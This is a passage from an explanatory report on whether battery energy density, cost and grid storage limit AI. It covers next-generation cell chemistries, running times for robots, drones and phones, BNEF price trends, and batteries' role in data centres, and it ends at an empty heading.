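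Better packing and less inactive material can raise energy density only so far. A pack that keeps 84% of its cells' energy per kilogram can gain at most 19% from better packing, which would take about 16 months at 13% a year. Cells can improve somewhat more. Cutting the inactive share of a nickel-based cell to 30% would bring it to about 343 Wh/kg, equivalent to five years of progress at 5% a year. Much larger gains require different electrodes.

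### Silicon and lithium-metal anodes

Silicon can hold 3,579 mAh/g, almost ten times as much as graphite. The cell's energy density rises much less because the cathode doesn't change. To store one amp-hour, a nickel-based cell needs about 4.9 grams of cathode and 2.7 grams of graphite. Replacing the graphite with silicon cuts the anode to 0.3 grams, which raises the energy per kilogram of electrode by just under half. If inactive parts made up half the cell's original weight and stayed as heavy, the energy per kilogram of the whole cell would rise by about a fifth.

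According to the review *Silicon Anodes for Next‐Generation Li‐Ion Batteries*, silicon anodes could take lithium-ion cells above 500 Wh/kg, though this would also require lighter cell designs. The American company Amprius reports around 450 Wh/kg for cells it already sells for aircraft and defence.

Silicon's weakness is that it swells by up to 400% as it absorbs lithium. The swelling cracks the particles and exposes fresh surfaces, which react with the electrolyte and use up lithium. The Amprius cells that Frith and colleagues describe lasted between 200 and 1,200 charging cycles. Mass-market manufacturers avoid most of the damage by mixing only a little silicon oxide, typically 2–10% by weight, into graphite. Cells that rely mainly on silicon are sold only in small volumes, for uses in which low weight justifies a high price.

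Pure lithium metal holds slightly more charge per gram, 3,860 mAh, because it needs no host material. Companies sold lithium-metal batteries in the late 1980s, but safety problems led to recalls, and graphite replaced the lithium metal. The main danger is that lithium builds up unevenly during charging and forms branches, called dendrites, that can reach the other electrode and short-circuit the cell. Dendrites that break off no longer store charge.

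Thin lithium foil is also hard to make. A typical cell needs a layer about 19 micrometres thick. Ordinary extrusion produces foil at least 100 micrometres thick, and rolling can thin it to about 20 micrometres, but in early 2023 Frith and colleagues knew of no plant able to make lithium foil at the scale car batteries require.

The highest energy density cited here for a rechargeable cell is over 700 Wh/kg, reported by Dumé (2023) in *Lithium-ion batteries break energy density record* for a lithium-metal pouch cell made in a laboratory. The cell combined a thin lithium anode with a cathode rich in lithium and manganese, a type that tends to release oxygen and degrade. The record shows what is chemically possible, but it is weak evidence of what manufacturers could sell.

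### Solid-state batteries

Solid-state batteries replace most or all of the liquid electrolyte with a solid. The solid stores no energy and is usually thicker and heavier than the separator it replaces, so it raises energy density only by making it practical to use a better electrode, often lithium metal. It may also make batteries safer, because the usual liquid is flammable.

Claims about battery energy density need checking. *Solid-state batteries have been just around the corner for decades* (Pasternack, 2026) describes how the Finnish start-up Donut Lab announced a solid-state cell with about double the usual energy density. In June 2026, a battery researcher and outside experts presented evidence that it was a lithium-ion cell with liquid inside.

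The highest energy density that a named outside tester has measured in a solid-state cell is 381 Wh/kg, according to *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030* (Popa, 2026). The testing company TÜV Rheinland measured it for Taiwan's ProLogium. The American companies QuantumScape and Factorial rely on their own figures. CATL has started trial production of 20 amp-hour solid-state cells and aims for 500 Wh/kg, according to *CATL pushes ahead with 20 Ah solid-state EV batteries* (Johnson, 2026).

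| Cell | Wh/kg | Wh/L | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantumScape | 301 | 844 | Pilot production line |
| ProLogium | 381 | 900 (company figure) | About 0.5 GWh a year |
| Factorial | 391 | 748 | Tests in cars |
| CATL | 500 (target) | – | Trial production |

These figures are all for cells. A pack would have a lower energy density, and some designs lose more than usual because they need equipment to squeeze the cells. Solid layers don't flow back together when the electrodes swell and shrink, so they lose contact unless something presses on them. *Advanced parametrization for the production of high-energy solid-state lithium pouch cells* reports 280–310 Wh/kg in the laboratory, but the cells had to be heated to 45 °C and kept under about 37 times atmospheric pressure.

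Manufacturing is now the larger obstacle. *Solid-State Production Timelines* (Hawkins, 2026) compared five leading programmes, including Toyota's and Samsung's. All had working cells, but none had made them for sale on a gigafactory-scale line. LG Energy Solution, a large Korean battery maker, says the difficulty is in making large cells, and expects solid-state batteries to reach phones a decade before cars.

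China's government wants the first large-scale use of all-solid-state batteries by 2030. CATL plans small-scale production in 2027 and mass production around 2030, but its chairman, Robin Zeng, rates the technology at four on a scale where nine means ready for vehicle production. He also says there is very little chance of fitting it to a million cars before 2030. The IEA expects solid-state batteries to remain limited to premium vehicles until the first half of the 2030s and considers humanoid robots a possible early market. Semi-solid cells, which still contain some liquid, are already on sale.

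### Lithium-sulphur and sodium-ion

Lithium-sulphur batteries replace both the graphite anode and the heavy metal-oxide cathode. Sulphur reacts with lithium to form lithium sulphide (Li₂S), which weighs only 45.9 grams per mole, and the reaction transfers two electrons for each Li₂S unit formed. At about 2.2 volts, this gives a theoretical energy density of 2,570 Wh/kg, close to the 2,500 that *Developing Cathode Films for Practical All‐Solid‐State Lithium‐Sulfur Batteries* cites.

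Actual cells reach about a fifth of that. Bergschneider and colleagues put the best at around 500 Wh/kg, while specialist and pilot cells range from about 300 to 450 Wh/kg. Sulphur conducts electricity poorly, and some of its compounds drift to the anode and react with the lithium there, which shortens the battery's life. The cells also take up more space than lithium-ion cells for the same energy, a drawback in cars and phones. The American company Lyten is seeking commercial approval for uses such as drones and satellites, where low weight matters more than volume or a long life.

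Sodium-ion batteries work like lithium-ion batteries but use sodium, a heavier and more abundant metal. They store less energy than lithium-ion batteries of the same weight, with the latest cells reaching up to 175 Wh/kg, and the gap is larger by volume. But they need no lithium and keep around 90% of their capacity at −40 °C.

Sodium-ion batteries are also much closer to mass production than solid-state batteries. Cars with sodium-ion batteries went on sale in China in late 2023, and the Chinese companies CATL and BYD are expanding production. But factories can still make only about 1% as many sodium-ion cells as lithium-ion cells, according to the IEA.

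### Why batteries don't improve like chips

Chipmakers improved computing for decades by shrinking transistors. A transistor only has to represent a 0 or a 1, and a smaller one can do that with less energy while leaving room for more transistors. A battery, however, has to store charge. Each lithium ion accounts for one electron and needs a certain number of host atoms, so halving the size of the electrode particles doesn't change the theoretical energy per kilogram. But smaller particles let a battery charge and discharge faster, which is why iron-phosphate cathodes use tiny ones.

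Under the formula, energy density can improve only by moving more electrons, raising the voltage or using lighter materials. Lithium is already the lightest metal, and higher voltages break down the electrolyte. New materials can still bring large gains, but each is a separate chemistry problem. Solving one doesn't make the next easier, unlike with transistors, where each reduction in size helps engineers make the next.

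The energy density of today's best nickel-based car cells could double fewer than four times before reaching the theoretical limit for lithium-air batteries, which react lithium with oxygen. That limit is about 3,460 Wh/kg, 13 times the density of the car cells, and it assumes a cell with no inactive weight. Batteries would reach it in under eight years if they improved by 40% a year, the rate at which AI chips have become more energy-efficient, but would take more than 50 years at 5% a year.

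### Why data centres don't need denser batteries

Buyers of stationary batteries already give up energy density for other advantages. Iron phosphate batteries made up over 90% of stationary storage installations in 2025, according to the IEA, even though the best nickel-based cells hold about 29% more energy per kilogram. Ziegler and Trancik suggest that batteries designed without tight limits on weight and volume might get cheaper more quickly.

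Denser batteries would also not increase a data centre's electricity supply, because a battery can only return energy that a power plant has already generated, minus some losses. If energy density doubled, a data centre's batteries could take up half the space, but the site would still need the same generating capacity and grid connection.

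## Robots, drones and phones: AI that runs on a battery

Energy density can directly limit AI only in machines that carry their own power. It limits flying machines far more than ground machines, which can usually reach a charger.

One relation covers all of them:

running time = pack energy / average power

A machine's average power is the sum of what it uses for movement, on-board computing and everything else, such as sensors and radio. A bigger battery stores more energy, but its weight raises the power needed for movement.

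### A humanoid robot

Figure AI's *F.03 Battery Development* reports that the American company's Figure 03 robot has a 2.3 kWh battery pack and runs for five hours "at peak performance". That is an average draw of 460 W (2,300 Wh / 5 h). Full-size humanoids typically run for two to four hours, according to the Chinese maker UBTech, which was responding to criticism of its U1 robot's battery (TechNode, *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four*, 2026).

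If energy density rises 5% a year and the pack's weight and the robot's power draw stay the same, the robot will be able to work an eight-hour shift on one charge in ln(8 / current hours per charge) / ln 1.05 years.

| Running time today | Increase needed | Years at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 4-fold | 28 |
| 4 hours | 2-fold | 14 |
| 5 hours (Figure 03) | 1.6-fold | 10 |

The consultancy Bain was more optimistic. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Bain put the typical running time at two hours and thought a full eight-hour shift might be a decade away without breakthroughs in energy density. Running time would have to grow 15% a year to reach eight hours in ten years, so most of the improvement would have to come from larger packs or lower power draw.

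A larger pack is a realistic option for a humanoid. Figure 03 weighs around 60 kg, according to nextpit's *Figure 03*. At an assumed 200 Wh/kg, its pack would account for 11.5 kg of that. Suppose, pessimistically, that the robot's entire power draw rises in proportion to its weight. With a pack of m kilograms, the running time in hours is

t = 200m / (460 × (48.5 + m) / 60)

Running the robot for eight hours instead of five would take a battery pack of about 21.5 kg, or 4.3 kWh. The extra 10 kg would bring the robot's weight to 70 kg and raise its power draw by 76 W, to 536 W. The pack would have to grow by 87% to give 60% more running time, and the added weight equals half of the robot's maximum payload.

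Figure AI doesn't publish how the 460 W divides between movement and computing. *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025), a review of other robots, found that motors usually use the most power and computing comes second. But in a slow, wheeled robot, computing can use more than the motors. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026) examines one called Stretch 3, which has a 216 Wh battery and uses 30 W for its motors and sensors. With a 6 W board that only transmits data, it would run for six hours. The most demanding on-board computing would drain the battery up to 160% faster, which implies about 64 W for computing and a running time of 2.3 hours.

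On Figure 03, the same 64 W would be only 14% of the total. Removing it entirely would add about 50 minutes.

### Small drones

A drone uses power just to stay in the air, so weight matters more than in most other battery-powered machines. The Chinese drone maker DJI sells two batteries for its Mini 5 Pro.

| | Standard battery | Larger battery |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 19.5 Wh | 33.5 Wh |
| Battery weight | 71 g | 117 g |
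| Total weight | 250 g | 296 g (calculated) |
| Maximum flight time | 36 min | 52 min |
| Average power (calculated) | 32.5 W | 38.7 W |

The larger battery stores 72% more energy but lengthens the flight by only 44%, because average power rises by 19%. The comparison is approximate, since DJI tested the two batteries at slightly different speeds. For ordinary use, with some charge left for landing, DJI gives flight times of 21 minutes with the smaller battery and 33 minutes with the larger one.

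Extra weight adds even more to power use in a hover. In theory, the power needed to hover rises with weight to the power of 1.5, because the rotors must push harder on air that is also moving faster. *COMET* (2025), a paper on a two-rotor drone, reports figures close to this. Increasing the drone's weight by 55%, from 1,250 to 1,940 grams, raised its power from 163 W to 323 W, a rise of 98% compared with the 93% that theory predicts.

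It follows that a larger battery eventually makes the flight shorter. If the battery weighs m and the rest of the drone weighs M, hover time is proportional to

m / (M + m)^1.5

Hover time is greatest when the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone (m = 2M). For the Mini 5 Pro, that would mean a battery five times as heavy as the standard one, and the drone would hover only about 60% longer, even if its frame and motors could carry the load.

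Higher energy density has no such penalty, so 5% more energy at the same weight gives 5% more flight time. That helps explain why the Mini's batteries store 274 and 286 Wh/kg, compared with 160–220 Wh/kg for typical nickel-based car packs. If energy density improved by 5% a year, flight time would still take 14 years to double.

On very small drones, the AI hardware's weight is a bigger problem than its electricity use. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (Zango and Lan, 2026) describes a 4.4-gram AI board for a 27-gram drone. The board raises the electronics' power use by about 1.5% but cuts flight time from about 440 seconds to 340. The added weight alone would account for nearly all of that loss.

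### Phones and cars

*Sustainability Is Not Linear* (Ehsani, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) reports how much energy eight language models used to write a summary of up to 100 tokens on a Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), used about 50 joules, and the largest, with 9 billion, used over 300. That is roughly 0.5 to 3 joules per token, not counting the screen and the phone's other background use.

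An illustrative 19 Wh phone battery holds 68,400 joules. One summary would use 0.07% of that with the smallest model and 0.44% with the largest, so short replies use little of the battery. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens would use far more, 7% of the battery at the smallest model's rate and 44% at the largest model's.

Energy per token is this high partly because the phone reads 1–3 gigabytes from memory for every token, as *MNN-AECS* (2025) explains. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token avoids much of this energy use. Ehsani and colleagues tested one with 7 billion parameters that used about as much energy as ordinary models with 1–2 billion.

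Heat can stop a long task well before the battery runs out, in which case a denser battery would not help. In *EnerInfer*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent a phone one request after another. At full speed, its case warmed from 37 °C to the 42 °C comfort limit in 40 seconds, after 690 tokens. Running the chips more slowly delayed this to 165 seconds and 1,784 tokens.

A self-driving car has much more energy to spare. For example, an electric car that uses 150 Wh per kilometre to drive draws 7,500 W at 50 km/h. A 500 W computer would add to that and account for 6% of the total. Its share would rise to 14% in traffic averaging 20 km/h, because the computer's energy use depends on time, while the motor's depends mostly on distance.

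### Charging, swapping and plugging in

For a robot that works near a charger, the time lost to charging matters more than the time between charges. The share of the day it can work is

running time / (running time + charging time)

Figure 03 charges at 2 kW, so a full charge takes at least 69 minutes. Agility Robotics, another American maker, designed its Digit 5 humanoid to work for 90 minutes after charging for nine, according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026). That is a 10-to-1 ratio of working time to charging time, compared with 2 to 1 for Digit 4. Swapping batteries is faster still, and UBTech's new Walker S3 can do it in 30 seconds, according to Faisal's *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (2026).

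| Robot or method | Share of time working | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 4 | 67% | 16.0 |
| Figure 03 | 81% | 19.5 |
| Digit 5 (design target) | 91% | 21.8 |
| 30-second swap every two hours | 99.6% | 23.9 |

Fast charging also makes a large pack unnecessary. A robot that draws 460 W needs only 0.69 kWh to work for 90 minutes, less than a third of Figure 03's pack. Agility hasn't yet shown this in customers' buildings, where early trials should begin in the first half of 2027.

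The table leaves out trips to the charger, and a ten-minute round trip would lower Digit 5's share from 91% to 83%. *Frequent dwell charging cuts robot battery weight* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a proposal from the head of WiBotic, which sells wireless chargers, to charge robots during the ten-second pauses in their work instead. A robot that averages 460 W and pauses for ten seconds every minute would need about 2.8 kW during each pause, before losses. That isn't far above Figure 03's charging rate, but every workstation would need a charger.

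Swapping batteries requires spare packs and a person or machine to change them. Two recent robots change their own packs: Galbot's S1 (TechRepublic, *Galbot’s S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*) and a Samsung humanoid (Ubergizmo, *Samsung’s New Humanoid Robot Swaps Its Own Batteries To Work 24/7*, 2026). Swapping also makes advertised running times harder to interpret. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) suggests the robot runs for eight hours on one charge, while Faisal describes eight-hour shifts on two swappable batteries.

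A robot that stays at one workstation can run on a cable instead of a battery. Bain (2025) expects the most promising short-term uses to come from robots with wheeled or fixed bases, which also don't use energy on balancing.

### Sending the computing elsewhere

A robot can also send its camera images to a data centre or a nearby server and receive instructions back. This saves battery energy by shifting the electricity demand to a plugged-in computer. It also lets the robot use a more powerful computer than it could carry. One model that Pohland and colleagues tested needs over 120 gigabytes of memory and took 19 seconds per step on the best on-board computer, while the task requires less than one second per step.

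A robot may fail more often when its instructions are delayed. Pohland and colleagues had two robot arms pass a roll of tape between them and put it in a box. The arms succeeded in 80% of 20 attempts with each of two computers, a remote data-centre GPU and the best on-board computer. With a weaker on-board computer, which took 440 milliseconds to produce each set of movements, success fell to 30%. When the team used a nearby server and added a network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way, success fell from 80% to 70%. This is weak evidence that such a short delay matters, because the drop would amount to two more failures in 20 attempts.

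Radio capacity also limits offloading. The three cameras sent about 100 megabits per second, so a few dozen robots could fill a local network. Compressing the video to 12 or 6.5 megabits per second made the arms less accurate. Offloading therefore suits slow decisions, such as planning a route, better than fast reactions, such as catching a fall.

Phones can rely on a remote model more easily, since text takes little data to send and a short delay does no harm. In Zou and colleagues' text-editing test, the phone drew about 1.4 times as much power when it ran the model itself as when it used a remote one.

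More efficient chips will help most in robots where computing takes a large share of the power, such as Stretch 3. If Figure 03's computer draws the assumed 64 W, eliminating that draw would lengthen running time by only 16%. Cutting the rest of the robot's power use by 20% would lengthen it more, by about an hour. Makers may also use better chips to run larger models instead of saving energy. UBTech gave the Walker S3 500% more computing capacity than its predecessor.

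### What limits robots at work

Robots have already worked full shifts with today's batteries. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes ten-hour shifts on weekdays, more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly Plant* (2025) reports that two robots took part. One robot working ten hours every weekday would take about six months to reach 1,250 hours, so the two may have taken turns, leaving time to charge, but Figure AI doesn't say so. The company names the forearm as the main hardware failure and doesn't mention the battery among its lessons. Because Figure AI is reporting on its own robots, this is weak evidence that charging caused no trouble, but it does show that charging didn't prevent the work.

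Reliability looks like a bigger obstacle. Xiaomi's humanoids completed an eight-hour shift sorting parts at its car factory, and their success rate rose from 90.2% in March 2026 to 98% in July, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). IIoT World reports that the Chinese maker AGIBOT claims a success rate of over 99.9% for its G2 robot, which loads tablets into test stations around the clock with under 4% downtime. The G2 handles about 3,000 tablets a shift, so a 98% success rate would leave 60 failures for someone to fix, compared with three at 99.9%.

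McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* ranks safety around people as the first problem to solve and running time as the second, ahead of dexterity and price. It attributes most of the lost operating time to the battery, and expects short running times to confine humanoids to pilot projects. But the two remedies it recommends, battery swapping and fast charging, don't depend on cells with higher energy density.

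Cheaper robots would make the battery less of a problem, even if running times stayed the same, because making up for the lost time would cost less. If a robot works 67% of the time, like Digit 4, it takes one and a half of them to do the work of one that runs nonstop. McKinsey puts the cost of today's prototypes at $150,000–500,000, so the extra half costs at least $75,000. At the $20,000–50,000 McKinsey considers necessary for wide use, the extra half would cost $10,000–25,000.

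### Where the battery is a real limit

Battery capacity limits machines that must work far from power and can't simply carry a bigger battery. Small drones on long flights are the clearest case. The limit is less severe for ground robots, but it still affects them at remote sites without chargers. Bain expects that robots won't take on work such as materials handling in mines until they can last a full shift without intervention. Battery capacity also limits a phone that must run a large model for a long time without a connection, although the phone may overheat before the battery runs out.

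In factories and warehouses, limited battery life is mostly an inconvenience, which companies can work around with chargers, spare packs or extra robots. It is also mostly an inconvenience for short AI replies on a phone and for computing in an electric car. A home robot can return to its charger between chores, so it can still be useful with a two-hour running time, though it can't do long jobs.

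## Battery cost and what grid storage can do

Battery pack prices fell about 16% a year between 2010 and 2025, while the energy a cell stores per kilogram has risen by at most 5% a year. Cheap batteries help data centres get more out of existing power plants and wires, but they can't replace a plant that has to run all year.

### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually make a product more cheaply as they gain experience with it. A learning curve describes the pattern with one equation:

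price = initial price × (cumulative output / initial output)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output, which is everything manufacturers have made so far, multiplies the price by 2^(−b), so a larger b means the price falls faster. The learning rate is the percentage fall in price per doubling, or 1 − 2^(−b).

Ziegler and Trancik estimated a learning rate of 20% for lithium-ion cells between 1992 and 2016, which makes b about 0.32. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by 89%. They also found that the price fell 13% a year. Together, the two rates imply that cumulative output doubled about every 19 months.

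The energy density of cells also rose over those years, which matters to buyers of laptops and cars. When Ziegler and Trancik counted density as part of the service a battery provides, the price of that service fell 17% a year and 27% per doubling. Density matters little to the owner of a grid battery, so the lower rates, which exclude it, are the relevant ones here.

Learning curves predict dates poorly. Earlier studies found learning rates between 14% and 30%, and simple projections from their data put cells at $20 per kWh anywhere from 2015 to 2042. Learning curves also don't prove that production causes prices to fall. Cell prices fell 40% with each doubling of patent filings, so research may explain part of the decline.

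### Prices since 2010

The research company BloombergNEF (BNEF) has surveyed battery pack prices every year since 2010. The average fell from $1,474 per kWh in 2010 to $108 in 2025, both in 2025 dollars, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025):

(108 / 1,474)^(1/15) = 0.84

That is an average fall of 16% a year, but the price fell faster in the early years. McCarthy, in *Chart*, gives a price of $365 for 2016, which implies a fall of 21% a year before then and 13% a year afterwards.

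Price declines can slow in this way even if the learning rate stays the same, because cumulative output takes longer to double when annual output grows more slowly. Electric vehicles used over 70% of all batteries in 2025, and the IEA found that their battery use grew by almost 30% that year. If total output kept growing by 30% a year, cumulative output would double every 2.6 years, and a 20% learning rate would lower prices by about 8% a year. Pack prices fell 8% in 2025, although cell prices fell only 5%.

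The average battery pack price rose 5% in 2026, only the second increase since BNEF's survey began, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). BNEF had expected a further 3% fall.

| Average price per kWh | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packs | $111 | $117 | +5% |
| Stationary storage | $72 | $89 | +23% |
| Battery-electric vehicles | $102 | $104 | +2% |
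| All packs, China | $86 | $88 | +2% |
| All packs, Europe | $135 | $130 | −4% |
| All packs, North America | $125 | $145 | +16% |

(The 2025 average is $111 here and $108 above, presumably because BNEF adjusts past prices for inflation. Joule Post calculated the other 2025 figures from BNEF's percentage changes.)

Stationary battery prices rose the most, but they had fallen 45% in 2025. These batteries still cost about 32% less than in 2024, and less than any other type of pack in the survey.

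### Why prices rose in 2026

At the end of 2025, China's factories could make an estimated 557 GWh of stationary cells a year, about twice what the world was buying. Demand then jumped, and iron-phosphate cells became harder to get. BNEF now expects the world to install 535 GWh of storage in 2026 (Colthorpe, 2026, *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year 'growth surge' in 2026*). That would use up nearly all of China's end-of-2025 capacity.

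Lithium's price at the start of 2026 was more than twice what it had been a year earlier, though still around 70% below its 2022 peak. The IEA attributes the rise to strong demand for storage, low stocks in China and supply disruptions, including the suspension of a CATL mine.

Much of that increase has since reversed. The price of lithium carbonate, the form in which much of the metal is traded, has fallen from a high of about 210,000 yuan a tonne to about 80,000, according to *全球储能电池组价格上涨23%，明年还有多少降本空间？* (陆, 2026). Tian Qingjun, an executive at the Chinese company Envision, estimates that this fall alone could make storage systems more than 15% cheaper.

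The chemistry roughly supports that estimate. An iron-phosphate cell at 3.2 volts has to move 11.7 moles of lithium to deliver one kilowatt-hour, which takes 0.43 kg of lithium carbonate. Real cells need somewhat more, so a price drop of 130 yuan per kilogram saves at least 56 yuan, or about $8, per kWh. That is around 13% of the price of the cheapest complete systems in China, which cost $63 per kWh in 2025.

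Taxes and trade barriers may last longer. China cut its tax rebate on battery exports from 9% to 6% in April 2026 and will end it in January 2027. In September it also introduced a 2% consumption tax on lithium-ion batteries, which will rise to 4% a year later. Tariffs and the cost of making batteries locally have pushed North American prices 65% above China's. Building factories outside China only partly reduces dependence on it, because almost all iron-phosphate cathode materials are made there. In October 2025 China announced export controls on these materials and the machinery to make them, then paused the controls for a year.

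BNEF expects the average price to fall again in 2027. Its head of battery supply chain research, Evelina Stoikou, said that prices had peaked in early 2026 and that such disturbances seldom change the trend over five or ten years (Kothari, *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*). The fall may be uneven, since CATL and its rival EVE Energy were still raising storage cell prices in September (Xiao, 2026, *CATL, EVE Energy lead Chinese manufacturers' battery storage cell price hikes*). The record low of 2025 was also partly artificial, because many makers of cathode materials were selling at a loss.

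Sodium-ion cells could eventually limit how much a lithium shortage raises prices. For now, they cost $80 per kWh in China, compared with an average of $58 for iron-phosphate cells.

### What a complete system costs

A working installation also needs inverters, cooling and controls. With these included, the average system cost $117 per kWh in 2025, 31% less than in 2024, according to ESS News' *Volta's 2025 Battery Report*. (Packs alone also averaged $117 in 2026, by coincidence.) American buyers pay far more. Joule Post puts Tesla's Megapack 3 at about $278 per kWh before installation.

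At those two prices, enough storage to run a 1 GW data centre for four hours would cost between $0.47 billion and $1.1 billion. The IEA estimates that an AI data centre of that size costs about $40 billion, so the battery would add 1–3%. The 2026 price rise of $17 per kWh for stationary batteries would add only $68 million. The rise matters much more to a grid storage company, which has no computing revenue and must recover the cost by buying and selling electricity.

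### How much storage the grid has

The Volta Foundation, a battery industry association, reported that the world added 104 GW and 257 GWh of storage in 2025, enough to run for about 2.5 hours at full output (257 / 104). BNEF's more recent figures are higher.

| | Power | Energy | Hours at full output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2025 (Volta) | 104 GW | 257 GWh | 2.5 |
| Added in 2025 (BNEF) | 112 GW | 307 GWh | 2.7 |
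| Forecast for 2026 (BNEF) | 188 GW | 535 GWh | 2.8 |
| Total at end of 2025 (Volta) | 267 GW | 610 GWh | 2.3 |
| Total at end of 2025 (BNEF) | 307 GW | 747 GWh | 2.4 |

The 45% growth in the title of Colthorpe's article doesn't match BNEF's own numbers, which imply installations will grow by 68% in power and 74% in energy. BNEF's recent forecasts have been too low. In late 2025 it still expected 247 GWh for that year, about a fifth less than the eventual total, and in October 2026 it raised its 2026 forecast from 459 to 535 GWh.

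Short-duration battery capacity in the United States rose from 1.7 GW in January 2021 to 43.4 GW in January 2026, according to IEEFA (2026), an energy think tank. It started from a tiny base but grew 1.9-fold a year, as fast as the power needed to run the world's AI chips has grown recently. If capacity reaches almost 90 GW by the end of 2027, as forecast, growth will slow to about 1.4-fold a year.

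Data centres now account for some of the demand for storage. BNEF raised its forecast for US storage by 30% in October after large cloud companies began placing firm orders, as Martucci (2026) reported in *BNEF ups US energy storage deployment forecast by 30%*.

### Storage moves energy but doesn't generate it

The world's grid batteries at the end of 2025 could have run 30 GW of AI, roughly the global total at the time, for about 20 hours (610 GWh / 30 GW), or 25 hours by BNEF's count. Power plants would then have had to recharge them.

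Storage can cover short peaks in demand. In a simplified example, a region's power plants can supply 10 GW. Existing customers use 7 GW on average, but 9.5 GW for four hours each evening. If a 1 GW data centre opens, evening demand will exceed supply by 0.5 GW. A battery holding 2 GWh (0.5 GW × 4 hours) can cover that shortfall, and the plants can recharge it overnight.

Now suppose the region adds 4 GW of data centres instead. Average demand rises to 11 GW, more than the plants can produce at any hour. No number of batteries can help, because there is never any spare energy to store. The region has room for 0.5 GW of data centres without storage and almost 3 GW with unlimited storage, but the higher figure assumes its plants can run at full output all the time, which real plants can't.

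Lists of new power capacity can mislead because they count batteries, which store electricity, alongside plants that generate it. The US Department of Energy expected 24.3 GW of new batteries in 2026, almost four times the new gas capacity, according to Fortune (2026). But a gigawatt of gas plant running at the average US capacity factor produces 5.1 TWh a year, while batteries use slightly more electricity than they return.

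### What batteries do for a data centre

AI servers' power draw can swing by over half within a second, partly because thousands of GPUs calculate in step during training and then slow down together while they exchange results. At a site with 1,000 MW of servers, a 50% swing is 500 MW, well over half of San Diego's average draw. Generators can't follow changes that fast, and repeated swings can disturb the voltage and frequency of the surrounding grid.

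A battery can absorb the swings by charging when the servers draw less than their average and discharging when they draw more. Suppose the draw alternates between 500 and 1,000 MW, with half a second at each level. To hold the site's demand at 750 MW, the battery must supply 250 MW for half a second:

250 MW × 0.5 s = 125 MJ = 35 kWh

That is only about half of what a typical European electric car's battery holds. The hard part is delivering 250 MW, which would require 250 MWh of storage in a battery that takes an hour to empty at full power. Nearly all of that energy would be free for other uses.

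Sites that generate their own power have the same problem. Some gas turbines can't ramp up quickly enough for the computing, so companies are pairing turbines with batteries at some of the largest AI sites, including Colossus in Memphis, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Are Finding a Surprising Way to Deploy Batteries*.

Batteries can also provide backup power. Data centres usually have diesel generators, plus small batteries that carry the load until the generators start. A larger battery could replace the generators in a short outage, but long outages are much more expensive to cover. Running a 1 GW data centre for two days would take 48 GWh of storage, which would cost $5.6 billion at the 2025 average system price, or 14% of the cost of the data centre. Diesel generators can keep running for as long as trucks bring fuel.

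Batteries can also carry a site through the few hours a year when the grid is short of power. Halving a 1 GW site's grid draw for four hours takes 2 GWh from batteries, and the servers keep running. Some grids may connect a site sooner if it can cut its draw this way. However, a battery drained to help the grid can't provide backup if the grid then fails, so the operator has to keep some charge in reserve.

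US data centres installed 0.5 GW of on-site storage in 2025, not counting ordinary backup batteries. Colthorpe reports that BNEF expects 4.9 GW in 2026 and a peak of 6.3 GW in 2027. The 2026 batteries would last an average of only 1.5 hours at full output, which suggests companies are buying them mostly to smooth power and cover short interruptions.

The IEA projects that data centres worldwide will have 20–25 GW of battery storage by 2030. The storage industry as a whole is on course to install that much about every seven weeks in 2026. A general shortage of batteries is therefore unlikely to delay data centres, even if the projection is several times too low. Some buyers could still have trouble getting batteries, especially in the United States, where tariffs and sourcing rules limit access to Chinese supplies.

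### Batteries or gas plants?

*The Storage Solution* (Burnand and Hitchcock, 2026), a report from researchers at Georgetown and Duke universities, argues that storage can keep the grid reliable, hold down bills and cut emissions as data centres and other large users connect. According to MATR's *Why batteries, not gas plants, should be data centers’ first choice* (2026), the report presents batteries as a cleaner, cheaper and faster alternative to gas plants. Part of the case is that one battery can serve several purposes, such as covering peak demand and protecting customers from price spikes.

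The strongest argument for batteries is speed. In PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, a battery takes about 20 months to build and a gas plant 44–50 months, according to estimates from the consultancy Brattle cited in an advocacy document, Resource Media's *Race to Power Data Centers Fact Sheet* (2025). But batteries also have to wait for grid connections. NRDC, an environmental group that supports storage, writes in *Unlocking Storage Is the Solution to Data Center Strain* that batteries could avoid the queue by connecting to local networks or sharing an existing power plant's connection. It doubts that either approach has yet been shown to work at the speed and scale required.

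Whether batteries are cheaper than gas plants depends on how long they have to run. A four-hour battery costs about $470 per kilowatt of output at the 2025 average price, and each additional hour adds $117. A gas plant can run for an extra hour for little more than the cost of fuel. The effect on emissions depends on what charges the battery. If coal or gas plants charge it overnight, the energy lost in the battery can raise total emissions.

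The larger objection is that the grid must have spare energy at other times to recharge the batteries. Data centres run day and night, so they use some of the power that would be spare in quiet hours. Another Duke group, the Nicholas Institute (2026), modelled different degrees of flexibility in data centres' demand and found that if flexibility is limited, new gas plants will probably be the main source of new utility power for data centres over the next five years. Moving computing work between hours and regions could instead save $40–150 billion over a decade in most scenarios and shift investment towards renewables.

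The two Duke-linked reports are compatible because batteries are one way to make demand flexible. Batteries can replace gas plants that would run for only a few hours on peak days, but replacing a gas plant that would run for most of the year would also require building wind or solar farms to charge the batteries.

### Storage that lasts for days

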